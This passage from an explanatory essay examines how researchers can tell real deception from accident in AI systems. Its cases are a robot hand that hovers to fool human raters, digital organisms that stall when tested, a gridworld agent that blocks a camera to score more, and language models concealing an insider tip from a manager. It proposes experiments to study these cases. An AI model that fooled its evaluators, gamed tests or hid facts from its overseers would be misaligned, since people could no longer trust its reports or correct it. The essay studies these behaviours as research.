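| Responds while running to a change in the evaluator's information | Never tested | Observed response to a cue that marked the test; never tested apart from that cue |
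| Represents what the evaluator believes | Never tested | Never tested |

The inference about persistence is stronger for the organisms. Lehman and colleagues report that randomizing the test inputs helped, as one would expect if stalling had spread because it got mutants past a test with fixed inputs. A control population in which the system measured every mutant but removed none would make the case firmer. Stalling would bring no advantage there, so it could spread only by luck or by sharing a genome with a useful task. Comparing twenty populations of each kind would show how much the test contributed to the spread of stalling.

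In Ofria's experiment, the test's numbers and the evaluation always occurred together. Someone with a saved genome could separate them. They would give the organism the test's numbers in the ordinary population, where nothing measures it, and unfamiliar numbers inside the test. If it stalled in the population and copied itself in the test, it was responding to the numbers rather than to the evaluation. This is the likely result, since the accounts mention no other cue.

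For the hand, OpenAI reports only one intervention, adding white lines to the scene. The lines could affect the hand's behavior only by changing the raters' choices, so any improvement required further training, and nobody reported how the old policy behaved with the lines present before that training began. The published animation shows the hand hovering in a scene that already contains the lines, which is weak evidence that the old policy kept hovering even when raters could tell it wasn't grasping the object. But OpenAI doesn't say when it recorded the clip, and the hand may have been partway through retraining.

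### Moving the camera

A better experiment would freeze the policy, so it can no longer learn, and then move the camera. In the earlier illustrative example, the ball is 2 m from the camera and the gripper hovers 40 cm in front of the ball. The experimenter moves the camera a quarter of the way around the ball, keeping it 2 m away. A policy that cannot sense the camera should put the gripper where it did before. From the new angle, the gripper would appear to one side of the ball, at a distance of 0.4/2 = 0.2 on the screen. The ball is 0.05 wide on the same scale, so the gap is four times the ball's width, and raters should easily see it.

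Next, the experimenter turns training back on, with raters watching from the new position. The raters stop choosing clips in which the gripper waits at the old spot. The policy might now learn a real grasp, but if hovering is still easier to learn, the gripper should end up on the line between the ball and the new camera.

Together, these results would show that the training process is sensitive to the raters and the policy is not. The policy would be like a key, which fits a lock only because a locksmith looked at the lock when cutting it. If someone changes the lock, the key keeps its shape, and the locksmith has to cut another.

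If the hand moved to the new line of sight before any retraining, the policy must have been sensing the camera or something that moves with it. If the hand still hovered at the old spot after long retraining, the raters' view probably hadn't kept it there.

If the hand's policy uses images from the raters' camera, moving that camera would also change the policy's input, and the hand might move strangely just because the scene looked unfamiliar. In the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues gave the policy and the reward model the same small pictures of the screen. To change only the raters' information, the experimenter would need a fixed camera for the policy and a separate, moving one for the raters. Christiano and colleagues took similar care for a different purpose when they blacked out the score on the Atari screens so that the networks couldn't read the reward from it.

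The retraining would also need a control group that gets the same number of comparisons from the old camera position, and several runs of each, because a single run could drift to a new spot by chance. Christiano and colleagues plotted only one run per task with human raters, but averaged several with a simulated rater, a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. In the camera experiment, the program would pick the clip that looked more like a grasp from its camera. Human raters wouldn't cost much either. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, and that a day of training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing.

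A third group of raters could watch from both positions at once. Only a gripper close to the ball appears to grasp it from two directions at right angles, so if hovering persisted because it misled people, it should disappear when the gripper is trained on this group's ratings.

Luo and colleagues did something close to the retraining half of this experiment when they retrained their robot on altered pictures. The change also stopped wrong-object failures from increasing on a physical robot, and a second vision model, RoboReward-8B, had caused the same kind of failure. But their results don't show whether a finished policy was sensitive to the model that scored it.

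The frozen-policy half would be easy to run in a much simpler environment, such as the Camera Dropbox game in *MONA* (2025), the paper behind the loan-application model mentioned earlier. An agent pushes boxes around a small grid, usually four squares by four, with a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera looks along the bottom row towards the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent earns 1 point for every box, minus 0.01 for each step. It can therefore score higher by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing all the boxes in. With two boxes, this earns 2 points instead of 1, before the step penalty. The designers' own scoring gives this strategy 0 because it subtracts a point for every box after the first.

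Suppose someone moved this camera to the top of the left column, looking down at the hole. An agent with no information about the camera would presumably still park a box in the bottom row, and the episode would end as soon as the first box dropped. An agent trained with many camera positions, and told which one was in use, could learn to block the camera's view from each one. That would show that the policy responds to the camera as it runs, but not that it responds to anyone's beliefs, because the camera in this game only triggers a rule.

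### What the manager already knows

Language models make it easier to change an evaluator's information, because the experimenter can describe it in the prompt. Shkolnikov did this in the preprint that contains the two-coin thought experiment. He describes four mistakes researchers can make when they infer a deceptive mechanism from a deceptive-looking output, and tests each on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Both are openly available, so he could inspect the probability each model gave to every possible answer before a separate, often partly random, rule picked one.

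Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as proof that the choice existed earlier. He showed two models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so each model's internal state was identical too, and it could not have held a different secret in each run. Yet when he later asked which option the model had chosen, its answers were spread over all ten. The models could retain a secret choice when the prompt supplied one. When a line in the prompt set the choice as number 8, they gave that answer about 99.9% of the probability. When he asked for the option's value instead of its number, both models got it right in all 160 cases.

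Neither the hand nor the organisms report anything about themselves, so this mistake has no direct counterpart here. The closest is "Let's play dead", which Ofria supplied on the organisms' behalf.

Selection misattribution means taking an output as evidence that the model preferred it. "Selection" here refers to picking an answer, not to evolution. Shkolnikov gave the models a twenty-line equipment log and asked questions such as whether more than five entries recorded a warning. In most cases, the rule for picking an answer excluded the false one. The false answer remained possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one answer in five was false. Some of these false answers came up even though the model had given the true answer a higher probability. He also let an outside random process choose between "yes" and "no", and it returned the false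 answer about 53% of the time.

The distinction between deception and accident applies to systems without language. A policy in training acts partly at random, and Christiano and colleagues gave their policies a small bonus for randomness to keep them exploring, so a single clip of a hovering hand could show a chance movement. Determining what the policy favours would require knowing the share of attempts in which it hovers, which OpenAI did not publish.

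Even a real preference for a false answer may have nothing to do with misleading anyone. Shkolnikov calls the failure to check this utility misattribution. To test for it, he rebuilt a well-known experiment in which a model plays Alpha, an automated trading system. Alpha receives a confidential tip about a merger and buys the shares, and a manager called Amy later asks about it. Shkolnikov compared the probability of the deceptive answer, $P(D)$, with that of the truthful one, $P(T)$:

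$$q_D = \frac{P(D)}{P(D) + P(T)}$$

If a model gives 0.3 to the deceptive answer and 0.2 to the truthful one, $q_D$ is 0.6.

In some prompts Amy knew nothing about the trade beyond Alpha's report, and in others she had already seen the tip. Alpha's profits were safe either way. When Amy didn't know about the tip, $q_D$ was on average 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. The behaviour of a finished system therefore changed with a description of what someone else knew, and nobody has this kind of result for the robot hand.

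The result is harder to interpret than it looks. The effect was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when admitting the tip meant answering "yes", but only 8 points and 1 point when it meant answering "no". The two descriptions of Amy also differ in more than her knowledge, because only the one in which she knows repeats that the tip reached Alpha before the news was public. The repetition might prompt the model to give the true answer, or just make "yes" more likely.

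In a follow-up, Shkolnikov tried to separate some of these possibilities by varying how complete Amy's own records were and whether she would read the report. The first run failed its checks, and in the later one the models did not register the "partial records" condition as intended. He concludes that the follow-up does not show whether an expected change in Amy's beliefs explains the effect. Even here, where the prompt stated the evaluator's information, it remains open whether the models represent her beliefs.

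He also varied whether concealment saved or lost the profits. A model pursuing profit should conceal less when concealment loses the profits, but telling Alpha to maximise returns increased concealment in both conditions. When the honest answer was "yes", the instruction increased Gemma's concealment by 12 points if concealment saved the profits and by 3 if it lost them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. He treats this comparison as exploratory because the models had failed some of the questions that checked whether they understood the payoffs.

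The same check works on robots, as Luo and colleagues showed by changing the reward and training again.

The remaining mistake, emergence misattribution, is to assume that a model invented a deceptive strategy that it may have taken from its prompt or training data. Shkolnikov gave the models a goal and a reason to conceal the tip, then added a sentence explaining how to do it. This raised $q_D$ by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, so the goal and circumstances alone had not been enough to produce the same behaviour.

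The older cases are simpler on this point. OpenAI's system, which started by acting at random, had no stories about swindlers to learn from, and neither did Ofria's programs. Nobody supplied the tactic, so it must have arisen through trial and error. Shkolnikov still would not conclude that the hand had an aim of its own, because he counts an objective that comes from training as an outside one.

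His numbers deserve some caution because they come from a September 2026 preprint by one independent researcher and cover two models of moderate size. He registered most of his plans before collecting data, though not the plan for the experiment about supplied tactics, and he lists his failed runs and corrections. The distinctions depend less on the numbers, and researchers could use them even if the percentages differed in other models.

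### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind faced a related engineering problem. They wanted to evaluate deception detectors, which would flag when an AI system is trying to deceive someone. Testing a detector requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and they argue in their 2025 paper that the field doesn't yet have enough of them.

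Smith and colleagues think about the problem in terms of beliefs, desires and actions. If we know two of these, we can often work out the third. For example, a dog that wants food and believes nobody is watching will probably take the sausage from the table. An animal's desires are usually easy to guess, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations, so a biologist can infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain. Smith and colleagues compare saying that a model wants to reduce its training loss, the error that training minimises, to saying that an animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness. That may be true of the process that produced the animal, but the animal doesn't think about it.

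The robot hand's hovering is evidence of a belief about raters only if the hand wanted their approval. Replication is the natural goal to ascribe to Ofria's organisms, but it is also exactly what selection rewarded.

A language model's beliefs are also hard to pin down because they change with the prompt. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini held to this so firmly that they think the prompt may have changed what it believed about itself. If so, it was not lying when it called itself Qwen. In other tests, Gemini played characters such as a secret agent guarding a facility under the White House. It almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini when they told it to stop role-playing. The agent's false statements may have been fiction rather than an attempt to fool anyone.

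People often reveal their deception by acting against what they claim to believe. A model that only converses can contradict itself, but it takes no separate action that would show which statement it believes. Smith and colleagues therefore see some promise in studying systems that act. A robot hand acts and is unlikely to treat its task as fiction, but it makes no claims that its actions could contradict.

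Research on animals offers a way to investigate deception without settling what the animal wants. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as though it needed the toilet, then plays when its owner lets it out. The dog may be predicting what its owner will think, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. They suggest watching how the dog behaves when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, habit is the better explanation. They add that researchers still disagree about how well dogs understand other minds.

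Researchers could give a robot hand a similar test if it could learn about its raters. If the hand were trained with many camera positions and its policy received the current one as an input, it would probably learn to stay between the camera and the ball wherever the camera was. This would answer the question about the running system, because the hand would move when the raters' view moved. But the hand could still be following a simple rule about positions, as the dog may be following a rule about doors.

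The experimenter could separate deception from accident by switching the camera off, or giving the raters a second view, and letting the policy detect the change. Moving into place should also slightly reduce the hand's reward, so that it has a reason not to move. A hand that kept hovering in front of a dead camera would resemble the dog that goes on whining, while one that stopped would be adjusting to what the raters could find out. The hand that stopped might still have learned a separate rule for dead cameras, so the test is informative only if training never included one. Ward and colleagues' test of intention, which considers what an agent would do if the effect were already certain, needs the same kind of comparison.

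No single result of this sort would prove that the hand represented a rater's belief. But each time the hand responded correctly to a new way of changing what the rater knew, a collection of separate habits would become a less plausible explanation. Smith and colleagues would accept such evidence, because they hold that a system has a belief to the extent that ascribing one predicts its behaviour. They think finding an explicit representation inside the system might be enough to establish a belief, but isn't necessary.

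Deception is much easier to test for in simulated systems than in dogs. Smith and colleagues note that animal experiments can be hard to repeat, and a dog that has met a sceptical owner once may behave differently the next time. An experimenter can run copies of a frozen policy or saved genome through the same few seconds as often as she likes, changing one thing each time.
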